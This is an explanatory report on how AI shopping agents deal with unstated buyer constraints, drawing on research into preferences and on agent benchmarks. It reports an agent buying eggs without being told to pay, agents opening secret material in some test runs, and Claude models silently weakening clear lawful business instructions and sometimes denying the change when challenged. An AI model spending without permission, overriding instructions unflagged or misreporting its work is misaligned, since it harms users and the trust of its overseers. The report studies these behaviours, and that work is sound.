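One uncertainty was whether Fowler would have preferred four dozen cheap eggs or one dozen expensive ones. Operator had first found eggs at $5.99 a dozen on a site called Mercato, but meeting its $20 minimum order would have taken four dozen, at $23.96 before fees. The dozen on Instacart cost $13.19, and the fees and tip more than doubled that. His preference would depend on things like how many eggs his household eats. An agent can make a reasonable guess about that, and a wrong guess costs a few dollars.

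The other uncertainty was whether Operator had permission to buy, and knowing his taste better would not have resolved it. Even if Operator had picked exactly the eggs he would have chosen, he hadn't told it to pay for them.

The value-of-information rule gives the right answer in this case, which is to ask. If the agent asks and Fowler did want the eggs, he loses a few minutes. If the agent buys them and Fowler only wanted a price, he may lose the whole $31.43. If asking counts as a $4 loss, the agent should buy without asking only if it is more than 87% sure that Fowler wanted to buy, and the word "find" hardly supports that much confidence.

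Few buyers would accept this rule for small purchases, though. A $3 purchase can never cause an expected loss of more than $3, so an agent following the rule would never ask before making one. The calculation could include the loss of trust, and probably should, since Fowler's first worry was that the agent might go on a bigger spree. But the agent would then decide whether to spend without permission by estimating how much the buyer would mind. It is safer to require permission for every purchase and use the calculation only for matters of taste. The buyer can still give permission in advance, for example by telling the agent to reorder coffee whenever it runs low, at up to $25 a bag.

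Operator also asked too often. It kept stopping for logins and other details, which Fowler called one of its biggest limitations. Some stops were deliberate, because the agent had the user type in passwords so that it kept no record of them. Still, although it interrupted Fowler when it needed his help to continue, it did not check with him before spending his money.

### How often agents ask

*AM-Bench*, the test of computer tasks with missing information, shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of the 48 tasks, one with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models from the DeepSeek, GPT and GLM families with each of four harnesses, the software that feeds a model its information and carries out its actions. Each combination of model and harness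 attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the full instructions. A run counts as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to every constraint.

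| Instructions | Runs in which the agent asked | Success, no answers | Estimated success, with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

With full instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. When the constraints were missing, every task they finished violated at least one of them. The agents asked questions in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints, so even perfect answers would have helped in very few of those runs.

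The agents asked most when they didn't know what to produce and could not easily go on. In one run, the agent had to set permissions for a shared directory but wasn't told what they should be. It inspected the existing policy, changed nothing, and asked for "the desired permission configuration and required final action". A missing constraint, like an allergy the buyer hasn't mentioned, doesn't stop an agent in this way.

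Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test than missing ones because the instructions hint at a limit. In one scheduling task, the instructions prohibited clearly secret material but described some profile tools as resources for the submission, so it was unclear whether the agent could use those tools. Such hints made almost no difference: agents asked in 5.8% of runs with ambiguous constraints and 4.9% of runs with missing ones.

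Needless questions seem to have been uncommon. In any version, at most about 16% of the runs in which an agent asked something succeeded without an answer. The agents also often failed to ask when they were stuck. With one pairing of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal ended with the task unfinished and no constraint broken, and the agent had not asked for help in 57 of them.

How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents running in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. A company that builds a shopping agent on someone else's model can therefore probably change how often the agent asks without retraining the model. But asking more often may not help unless the agent asks about the constraints that matter.

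The rates in the table shouldn't be applied to shopping agents. They come from computer tasks with a five-minute limit, in which the agents may have behaved as if no one was there to reply, whereas a shopping agent in a chat window has a buyer who can answer. The agents' tendency to ask when they were blocked, but not when an action was risky, probably does apply to shopping.

Other recent benchmarks examine parts of the same problem. UnderSpecBench, by Huang and colleagues, gives coding agents unclear instructions and counts how often they act on the wrong target or go beyond the scope of the request. AppWorld-UL separately tests whether an agent seeks approval and whether it asks for missing details, which is close to the distinction between permission and taste. *LHAW* gives the agent a dedicated tool for asking the user questions.

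In *Learning to Ask* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that language models tend to make up a missing detail when a tool requires one, and they proposed prompting the models to ask whenever an unclear instruction stops them from going ahead. That helps with a blank date field but not with an allergy, which doesn't stop the agent from going ahead. Suri and colleagues (2026) came closer to the value-of-information rule in *Structured Uncertainty Guided Clarification for LLM Agents*. Their agent tracks its uncertainty about each detail a tool needs, estimates how much each possible question would help, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It covered more of the ambiguous tasks than agents that relied on prompting, and it asked fewer questions. Using the uncertainty estimates as a training signal also made small models better at deciding when to ask. But this method still starts from the details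 a tool requires, so it could miss an allergy too.

### Confirmation before payment

Most shopping agents fill the basket, show it to the buyer, and pay only after the buyer approves. Operator was supposed to work this way. According to The Washington Post, it was also supposed to ask for confirmation before other significant actions, such as sending an email. On banking sites the user had to watch the browser while Operator worked, and it was meant to refuse some tasks, such as filling in a job application. After the egg purchase, OpenAI said it was investigating why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the agent should ask.

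A reliable confirmation step would have prevented Fowler's purchase. Confirmation helps much less with unstated constraints, because the buyer has to notice the problem and the screen may not show it. A basket that lists "granola bars, 12-pack, $9" does not mention almonds. A buyer who sees "Boston, Friday, $129" may approve Flight A without learning that it takes 14 hours.

Buyers also overlook things that are on the screen. Suppose the agent has guessed the date, as before, and half of the buyers who see the wrong Friday notice it. The confirmation step then cuts the expected loss from $60 to $30. Asking "this Friday or next?" instead cuts it to $20 even if one buyer in ten answers carelessly, and to almost nothing if all buyers answer carefully. The direct question works better because buyers have to think about the date to answer it, but they can approve a basket without doing so. Someone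 who has approved forty correct coffee orders will probably not read the forty-first closely.

The screen can also contain errors. Operator reported a total of $19.68 for the eggs, nearly $12 too low, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the purchase, it might well have shown him that figure.

Some breaches leave no trace in the result. In one *AM-Bench* task, agents had to produce a report from a website's access logs. Huang and colleagues compared twelve reports by the same model and found them byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had opened secret material in some runs and not in others. Similarly, a buyer who approves a hotel booking can't see whether the agent gave the hotel their medical history to get an accessible room.

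A confirmation also shows only the option the agent chose, so it does little to protect buyers from constraints the agent invented unless the agent mentions what it rejected.

Developers could design the screen around the agent's guesses instead of the contents of the basket. For Flight A, the screen would show the 14 hours and two stops next to the price, because those are the unmentioned details the buyer would most likely object to. For groceries, the agent could write "I assumed no allergies" above the total. Buyers will stop reading if every order comes with a dozen such lines, so the agent has to choose the few assumptions with the highest expected loss. It would use the same calculation to decide which questions to ask.

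### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published guidance on how their models should interpret instructions. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and the company uses it in training them. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. Both documents cover the choice between following an instruction literally, acting on a guess about what the user wants, and asking, though neither is mainly about shopping.

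Anthropic and OpenAI both warn against following instructions too literally and against guessing too freely at what people want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) tells Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and to respect their right to make the decisions that are theirs to make. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage on the same tension from OpenAI's new Spec. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI thinks a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their ability to choose for themselves.

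The constitution's guidance on when to ask comes close to the value-of-information rule. Askell and colleagues note that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question while it keeps working, or making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. They want special caution before potentially destructive actions, since the moment just before one is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. For a shopping agent, that moment is usually the payment, at least when the ticket is not refundable.

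An older version of the Spec, from October 2025, gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, the assistant was to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This test is useful for purchases too. The agent has no reason to ask whether the buyer values an hour at $30 or $60, because it would choose Flight C either way, but it should ask which Friday they mean, because the answer changes the booking completely.

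The October 2026 version is more detailed. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and try to cover all the likely readings of an ambiguous one. It should check with people when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, or when an opportunity comes up that they might want to take. It can point out consequences they may have overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

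A shopping agent can cover several readings of an instruction while it searches, for instance by listing flights on both of the days that "next Friday" could mean, but it has to choose one reading before it pays, unless it buys a ticket for each day.

This guidance is also hard to reconcile with the first Boston calculation, which favours booking Flight C and gives at most a marginal reason to ask. The buyer did say "cheapest", and C is the most expensive of the three. On OpenAI's account, an agent that is 87% sure the buyer would prefer C has predicted a decision the buyer hasn't made yet. It should therefore show the buyer A and C, even though the expected loss from booking C without asking is only $5. A developer could defend this by arguing that the 87% is unreliable, since it rests on invented figures here and would rest on rough estimates in practice. The drawback is one more interruption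 for a buyer who would usually have been happy with C.

Two other changes affect buying. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from this context or let it override the details of a request. An agent that knows its buyer usually flies business class should therefore still follow a request for the cheapest ticket. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level, which no user can override, to the user level, where a user can override it explicitly. Unless the buyer says otherwise, an agent should still avoid side effects such as signing them up for a membership to get a discount, an offer Operator declined from Instacart.

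The two documents differ more in form than in what they imply a shopping agent should do. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue. Rules are easier to check, but he complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Most unstated constraints in shopping are difficult cases, because the agent has a decent guess, the stakes are modest and the buyer is busy.

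Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI has tested how well earlier models comply with the Spec as a whole, and reports rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover everything from safety to tone, so these rates don't measure how well the models decide when to ask.

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) provides more direct evidence about models that replace an instruction with their own judgement. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or changed the instruction without flagging it. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The next highest was Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 13.8%, and the 13 models other than Claude averaged 5.8%.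 The gap was widest in areas such as law, personnel and healthcare, where a model may have been trying to protect someone from a risky term.

Anthropic's guidance, by Askell and colleagues, tells Claude to say so when it declines all or part of a task, and not to hand over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of the changes, in about three-quarters of cases they admitted to substituting their own judgement. In another fifth, they deflected, denied the change or kept their caveats.

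AlShikh's requests were for documents, and a model has less reason to soften an order for coffee than a clause in a contract. The requests were also clear, so the models had nothing to infer or ask about. But someone who asked for particular payment terms can check the draft for them, whereas a buyer rarely sees the flights an agent passed over.

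## What if the buyer does not yet know what they want?

A clarifying question helps only if the buyer has an answer. Someone who has never missed a connection may have no view on whether 45 minutes is enough time to change planes, and someone who has only drunk dark roasts can't say whether they like light ones. Many researchers who study decisions think people often form preferences while choosing, so an unstated constraint may not exist until the buyer sees an option that violates it.

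Bettman, Luce and Payne argue in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998) that people can handle only limited information and often lack well-defined preferences, so they construct them in ways that vary with the task. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), Payne, Bettman and Schkade compare measuring such preferences to architecture, which builds something new, rather than archaeology, which uncovers what is already there.

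One view is that people have reasonably well-defined preferences that careful questions will bring out. In *Knowing What You Want*, a chapter published online in 2011, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein call this an "article of faith" among researchers. If it is true, an agent that asks a question and gets a poor answer should ask a better one. If buyers instead form their preferences as they answer and choose, the agent's questions and the options it shows help determine what they want.

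### Do preferences exist before the choice?

The main evidence that people construct preferences as they choose is that their choices change with the options around them. In the compromise effect, an option attracts more people when it is in the middle of a range. A buyer who sees all three Boston flights may pick Flight B partly because it is neither the cheapest nor the fastest. If the agent drops Flight A and adds a $240 nonstop with more legroom, Flight C becomes the middle option, and the same buyer may now pick C, even though their finances and dislike of travelling haven't changed.

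Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that such effects are real but thinks researchers have read too much into them. He thinks much of the evidence shows only that people struggle to judge absolute values and trade-offs, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. A traveller may not know whether $168 is a lot for a nonstop flight but still reliably prefer shorter journeys. He argues that people also have stable, inherent preferences, even about products that don't exist yet, and that these matter most once someone is using the product.

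The compromise effect itself depends on some stable preferences, as Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift point out in *The Synthesis of Preference*. Nobody would see Flight B as a compromise unless they already liked both low fares and short journeys. They suggest that people bring general dispositions to a choice, such as a liking for comfort or speed, and turn them into specific preferences when they meet specific products. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already have a taste for sweet things. They cite a model from 1993, by Tversky and Simonson, that combines the two views:

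V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is what option x is worth to the buyer regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is the effect of seeing x among the options S, and θ is the weight of that effect. If θ is zero, the agent only has to find out v. The larger θ is, the more the choice depends on which flights the agent shows.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Bettman and colleagues grant that people have firm and stable preferences for some things, and *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, argues that stable preferences are compatible with construction and that his idea of an "inherent" preference is unclear. An inherent preference is also hard to test for. When Simonson took a strong liking to a pillow in a shop, he may have discovered an old preference, or something about the shop may have produced a new one. An agent is safest assuming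 that the direction of a preference is usually stable but the exact rate often isn't. It shouldn't assume that the Boston buyer already has a figure in mind, such as $30 an hour, that the right question would reveal.

Some preferences exist but don't come to mind. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in an important decision, then showed them a longer list and had them tick whatever applied. In one study, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about it. They ticked 14.8 objectives on average, but their own lists had covered fewer than half of these. They rated the objectives they had missed almost as important as those they had listed (6.8 versus 7.4 on a nine-point scale). In another study, about choosing a business school, 35% of the students had failed to list the objective they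 later ranked first.

A list can also suggest objectives that people didn't already have, but the internship students weren't approving everything on it, since they gave only 2.9 to an objective the researchers had added as a check. The studies don't show whether the missing objectives would have changed anyone's decision, and ordering coffee involves far fewer objectives than choosing a career. Still, if students overlook half of what matters after a week's thought, a buyer typing one line on a phone will surely overlook something.

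"Anything else?" is therefore a weak question. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people listed more objectives when they saw category names, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. An agent booking a flight could ask whether the buyer has forgotten anything about timing, luggage or travel companions.

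### Showing options to draw out conditions

The Automated Travel Assistant, which Greg Linden, Steve Hanks and Neal Lesh described in 1997, used examples for this purpose. It let travellers enter constraints, then showed them the three flights that matched best, along with extreme examples such as the first and last flights of the day. A traveller who had said nothing about departure times might see a 6 a.m. flight and realise they were not willing to get up at four. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011), which develops the idea further, reports that the system ran online for several months.

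In example critiquing, the program shows an option, the user says what is wrong with it, and the program uses that criticism to choose the next one. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student looking for housing near a Swiss university. She asks only for the lowest rent, but she would also like an unfurnished place less than ten minutes away.

| Home | Rent (francs) | Type | Minutes away | Furnished | Score as a suggestion |
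|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | room | 17 | yes | already shown |
| 2 | 500 | room | 32 | yes | 0.125 |
| 3 | 600 | apartment | 14 | no | 0.451 |
| 4 | 600 | studio | 5 | no | 0.494 |
| 5 | 650 | apartment | 32 | no | 0 |
| 6 | 700 | studio | 2 | yes | 0.025 |
| 7 | 800 | apartment | 7 | no | 0 |

The search then runs as follows:

1. The program shows Home 1, the cheapest.
2. The student sees the furniture and says she would rather have an unfurnished place. The program adds this to her wish for a low rent and shows Home 3.
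3. She sees that Home 3 is 14 minutes away and asks for something within ten. The program keeps all three wishes and shows Home 4, which suits her best.

The program has to remember every criticism. If it only looked for the home most like the last one, it would answer her third request with Home 7, at 800 francs. When she complained about the rent, it would go back to Home 3, and she could keep seeing the same homes without ever seeing Home 4.

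Direct questions could also have misled her. If the program had first asked whether she wanted a room, a studio or an apartment, she might have said "apartment" only because apartments are more likely to be unfurnished. That answer would have counted against Home 4, a studio. Similarly, when a flight agent asks for a preferred airline, the buyer may name whichever one last flew them nonstop.

Example critiquing has a weakness of its own, which is that people criticise only what they can see. If every laptop on the screen weighs about three kilograms, a buyer may never think of asking for a lighter one. Viappiani and colleagues therefore add suggestions, options that are not the best match so far but probably would be if the user had one more preference. For each feature the student has not mentioned, the program assumes a 50% chance that she cares about it. It then estimates the chance that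 such a preference would favour a given home over all those that currently beat it. For Home 4, these chances are 50% for the type of home, 20% for distance and 50% for furniture:

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.494

Home 4 gets the highest score, so the program shows it beside Home 1. The extreme example, Home 6, is only two minutes away but scores 0.025, because Home 4 is nearly as close and costs less. Home 5 differs from Home 1 in every respect and scores zero, because cheaper homes offer everything it does. For the Boston buyer, this method would put Flight C next to Flight A, and the contrast between 2.5 hours and 14 hours would make the buyer think of travel time.

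In simulations, this method drew out more than 90% of the hidden preferences, both in a catalogue of 50 items and in one of 200. Extreme examples drew out half in the smaller catalogue and only 22% in the larger one. The trials with real students are better evidence, because the simulated users stated a preference exactly when the theory predicted they would.

Viappiani and colleagues put a student housing search online in the winter of 2004–05, in versions with and without suggestions. Among 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their first request, compared with 0.64 for the others. In a supervised study, 40 students used both versions and then went through all 100 homes to find the one they liked best. Those who started without suggestions had found that home 45% of the time, and 80% after switching versions. Those who started with suggestions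 had found it 72% of the time, and 67% after switching. The fairest comparison is between the first attempts, 45% and 72%, because everyone had had practice by the second.

The groups were small, with about 20 students each. The measure also assumes that each student had a true favourite, but looking through 100 homes may have shaped their tastes. With suggestions, the students chose homes that cost about 7% more on average. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign of satisfaction. They may be right, but an agent that earned commission could use well-chosen examples to sell people features they would not have missed.

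### Questions, examples and explanations

In June 2026, Irena Saracay, Ludwig Schmidt and Carlos Guestrin applied the same idea to AI shopping agents in *Beyond expert users*. Their model of the buyer, CoPref, uses a distinction from economics between three types of product feature, based on what a buyer needs before forming a preference.

| Type of feature | What the buyer needs | What the agent should do | Example |
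|---|---|---|---|
| Search | nothing more | ask a question | price, size |
| Experience | to see real options | show examples | the neckline of a sweater |
| Credence | knowledge of the subject | explain | viscose or lyocell fabric |

Air travel has credence features too. A one-stop trip may consist of two separate tickets, and then the second airline owes the traveller nothing if the first flight is late. A buyer who doesn't know this can't say whether they would accept such a booking.

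Saracay and colleagues tested the model on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. No participant could state a preference for all ten features without help. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Whether people needed help, and which kind, varied for every feature except gender, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of what to ask and what to show. These percentages may overstate how well the help worked, because any written answer counted as a preference, and someone who has just read an explanation of fabrics may feel obliged to write something.

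They then built a benchmark called CoShop, with 300 simulated users shopping for clothes, films or books. A language model plays each user, and the target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. At first the user knows only a few of their own preferences. Clothes shoppers start with about four out of 37 on average. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, searches the catalogue, and recommends five items. The user then picks one, judging only by the preferences they have formed by that point. The agent and user succeed if the user picks the target item.

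Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it was given every preference at the outset, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 had the highest score in any of the three categories, 56% on clothes, and no model scored above 20% on books. Part of the drop comes from having to hold a conversation, as GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% even when users could answer any question. Its average fell to 27.7% when some features required examples or explanations.

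The agents' instructions summarised the theory, yet none of the five models explained technical features without being asked. They showed examples, but often described only the features the user had already asked for. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions confirmed things the user had already made clear, and it ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Developers have since released stronger models, but models that search better won't necessarily describe more than the features the user mentioned.

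CoShop's users are simpler than people. They never need more than one example or explanation, forget a preference, or change their minds. Saracay and colleagues note that this should make them easier to help. Other design choices make the test harder than real shopping. The benchmark works out each feature's type from purchase records, so none of its 100 clothes shoppers can say whether they want something waterproof until they see examples, or vegan until they hear an explanation. Most real shoppers could answer both questions immediately. The program that identifies which features an agent's question is about was also right only 74% of the time.

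CoPref is short for "co-constructed preferences", but it is also closer to the retrieval view than to the constructed one. The item each user wants is fixed from the start, so the agent can reveal preferences but can't influence them. The benchmark therefore can't detect an agent that talks people into wanting something else.

### When the buyer sees nothing until the goods arrive

A buyer who delegates the whole purchase sees no examples or explanations. The agent can act on preferences the buyer states or has shown before, but the first option the buyer examines is the one they have already paid for. This hardly matters for the tenth bag of the same coffee, but it matters much more for a first tent or a first trip to Boston. The traveler may discover only at a second airport, late at night, that they would have paid $39 to avoid it.

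If preferences are partly constructed, there may be no single decision for the agent to predict, because the buyer might have picked Flight B from one list of options and Flight C from another. The general dispositions that Kivetz and colleagues describe are a better guide. They would rule out Flight A for most people, though they might not settle the choice between B and C.

Showing a few options first takes the buyer's time. The students took about eight minutes to choose a home with either version of the housing search. An interruption of that length was valued at $4 in the Boston example, which is trivial next to a year's rent but more than a fifth of the price of an $18 bag of coffee. The value-of-information rule therefore applies to showing examples as well as to asking questions. An agent might show two or three contrasting options the first time someone buys a type of product, store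 the reasons they give, and handle later orders alone.

### Can returns do the same work?

An agent could also treat each delivered product as an example and ask the buyer, "what would you change?", which would be a slow form of example critiquing. If Simonson is right that stable preferences matter most when people experience a product, a buyer's opinion of a sweater after wearing it for a week should be more reliable than their first reaction to a photograph.

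Learning only from deliveries would be very slow. Even with suggestions, the students in the supervised study went through about four rounds of examples before they chose a home. Without suggestions, a buyer might send back several sweaters before getting the right one, and a traveller can't return a 14-hour journey. The agent also learns little from a return without a reason, because it can't tell whether the sweater was too tight or the wrong colour.

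Buyers also learn more readily that they have overestimated an item than that they have underestimated it. In *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019), 646 people played an online game in which they spent a budget on bread and imaginary fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed number of points to the player, who at first saw only a rough guess at that number and learned the true one by buying the fruit. Players discovered most of their preferences. They bought fruits whose guesses were too high and learned the true value, but they tended to leave a fruit alone when the guess was too low, so they never found the error. Their losses from untried fruits shrank over the rounds but did not disappear.

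A shopping agent that relies on returns would have the same blind spot. Suppose brands A and B cost the same, and the agent believes the buyer would value a bag of B at $2 less than a bag of A, when they would actually value it at $3 more. The agent keeps ordering A, the buyer has no reason to complain, and at 26 bags a year they miss out on $78 of value. If the agent's belief were right, trying one bag of B would lose the buyer only $2 of value.

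Delaney and colleagues found that players were less likely to learn about fruits that seldom appeared, and that players with fewer rounds or smaller budgets learned less. Feedback after delivery should therefore work best for cheap things that people buy often, such as coffee, and worst for rare purchases, such as tents and honeymoons. Real feedback is also less exact than feedback in the game, which revealed a fruit's true value after a single purchase. An agent that orders an unfamiliar brand to find out whether the buyer likes it is experimenting with the buyer's money, so it should get permission first, perhaps to try a new brand for one bag of coffee in every ten.

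## How well do current agents fill the gaps?

In November 2026 the payments company Visa published a test of how AI agents handle shoppers who leave out some of their needs. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models from 12 developers 15 shopping scenarios, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model attempted each scenario three times, for a total of 990 runs. The shopper was also an AI agent, which had a list of needs but volunteered only some of them. The agent being tested had to find out the rest in conversation and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if the shop had none.

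In one scenario, the shopper wants a new television, mentions a brand a relative recommended, and has a membership with a particular supplier. The shopper doesn't mention a budget, a games console, or family videos in a format that only some screens support. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, adds that the list for television shoppers included a 30-day return window.

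Overall, the models passed 57.2% of runs. The best two, Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse, passed 82.2%, and the worst passed 28.9%. According to Roberts, a Claude agent came third with 76% and an OpenAI agent sixth with 64%. A Taiwanese news report from a week later, *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), gives an overall rate of 56.6%, or about six fewer passing runs.

### Wrong purchases and missed questions

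To count toward the 57.2%, an agent had to uncover every need on the list and make the right decision. An agent that bought the right television without learning about the return window failed, because Visa wanted to rule out lucky guesses. The share of correct decisions must therefore be at least 57.2%, and is probably higher.

The failures divide according to whether the agent bought anything:

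| Outcome | Share of all runs |
|---|---|
| Passed | 57% |
| Failed after buying something | 23% |
| Failed without buying anything | 20% |

The second row counts both wrong products and products that may have been fine but that the agent chose without enough information. Visa's announcement doesn't give separate figures for the two, so wrong purchases account for at most 23% of runs. In the third row, the shopper mainly loses time, which is usually a much smaller loss than buying a television that doesn't work with the console.

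The five models that uncovered the most needs passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap comes from the pass rule itself, because uncovering the needs is half of it. Price is a more independent predictor of passing. The five models that cost the most to run passed 67.1% of runs, compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

The agents were also inconsistent. A model passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. That figure would have been about 19% if every attempt had been independent with a 57.2% chance of success, and about 57% if each model had always repeated its first result. The actual figure is between the two, so some combinations of model and scenario were clearly easier than others, but a model that passed a scenario once often failed it on the next attempt.

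Visa sells products for agent payments and has an interest in how people see this market, though it's hard to say which way that would bias the results. The test stops before checkout, so it doesn't cover mistakes such as Operator's failure to ask before paying for Geoffrey Fowler's eggs.

### Knowing a requirement and meeting it

Visa's shopper could supply every missing detail if the agent asked. Du, Li and Zhang (2026), in *EComAgentBench*, spread the requirements over three places instead. Their 662 tasks use real Amazon products and average ten requirements each. About 60% of the requirements are in the opening request, though the request only hints at some of them. Another 20% are in a profile that the agent can open, and the last 20% come out only if the agent asks the right question. The agent has up to 100 steps to recommend one product. These are the results for four of the seven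 models:

| Model | Met, in the request | Met, in the profile | Met, revealed by asking | Whole task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% | 47.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 19.5% |

Almost every model opened the profile, so the lower scores in that column come mostly from failing to use the information in it. For example, an agent can apparently read that a buyer wants a black charger and still recommend a white one.

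The agents had more trouble with hinted requirements than with stated ones. The seven models averaged 51.8% on tasks where the request hinted at no more than one requirement, and 27.2% on tasks with three or more hints. Adding stated requirements had no such effect, so the number of requirements alone does not explain the drop.

The models differed greatly in how often and how early they asked questions. GPT-5.4 asked the shopper a question in every task, almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 and two others searched first and asked in only 10% to 20% of tasks, usually more than halfway through. Yet Opus's recommendations met 68.6% of the requirements that an agent could learn only by asking, nearly as many as GPT-5.4's. Opus can't have known about most of these requirements, but presumably its longer searches often led to the one product that met all the others, and that product met these too.

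This works in a test where every requirement comes from a single target product. It would work less well for a nut allergy, because an agent can't infer the allergy from the rest of a snack order. Scoring only the agent's choice can therefore overstate how much it knew, which is a good reason for Visa's stricter rule.

### When nobody is there to ask

*Implicit Intelligence*, by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, tests whether agents meet requirements that users expect but never state. The agent gets a short request and a simulated iPhone. It can't ask anyone questions, so it has to discover these requirements by exploring the phone. In one scenario, two colleagues want to listen to a podcast on one pair of AirPods, with an earbud each. Connecting the AirPods does what the user asked, but each listener then hears only one stereo channel. The agent should also switch the phone to mono sound, correct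 a volume balance that strongly favours one ear, and restart the podcast, which stops when the sound setting changes.

GPT-5.2-pro, the best of 16 models, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 39.5%, and the weakest model, a small one from Google, in 4.9%. The models' partial scores were much higher. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were partial.

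The test scenarios were selected for difficulty, so the scores don't show that agents fail at half of everyday requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had a program revise each draft scenario until a leading model failed it. They then kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one other passed completely. As a hypothetical example, suppose they had started with 1,000 ordinary requests, 900 of which every model could handle. Only the other 100 could enter the test. A model that passed 48 of those would score 48%, although it had handled 948 of the original 1,000, or about 95%.

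The selection makes the test useful for comparing models and for studying how they fail. Looking at 156 partly successful attempts, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found three common patterns:

- The agent acted without checking for relevant facts, such as a clash in the calendar.
- It switched on a feature but not the settings the feature depended on.
- It changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary.

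The first is the closest to shopping, where it would mean ordering coffee capsules without checking which machine the buyer owns. But few of the scenarios concern shopping. The phone's 303 possible actions cover areas such as documents, media, location and sharing.

Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and the results give little basis for predicting how the newer models would do. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 only 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 33.7%. Extra reasoning time raised two models' scores by about 1.5 percentage points and left the others' scores unchanged or slightly lower.

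Some unstated constraints are the same for every buyer. A traveller who asks for a day of sightseeing doesn't say that the museum must be open, but the agent can check this without knowing anything about the traveller. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes many such constraints in 120 travel tasks and 120 shopping tasks. A main attraction might be closed on the planned day, or a flight might have too few seats left. In the shopping tasks, the request often omits the buyer's clothing size or delivery address, which the agent has to look up, and a set of coupons can make a higher-priced item the cheaper choice.

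| Model, using maximum reasoning | Travel plans fully correct | Baskets fully correct | Requested products found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% |
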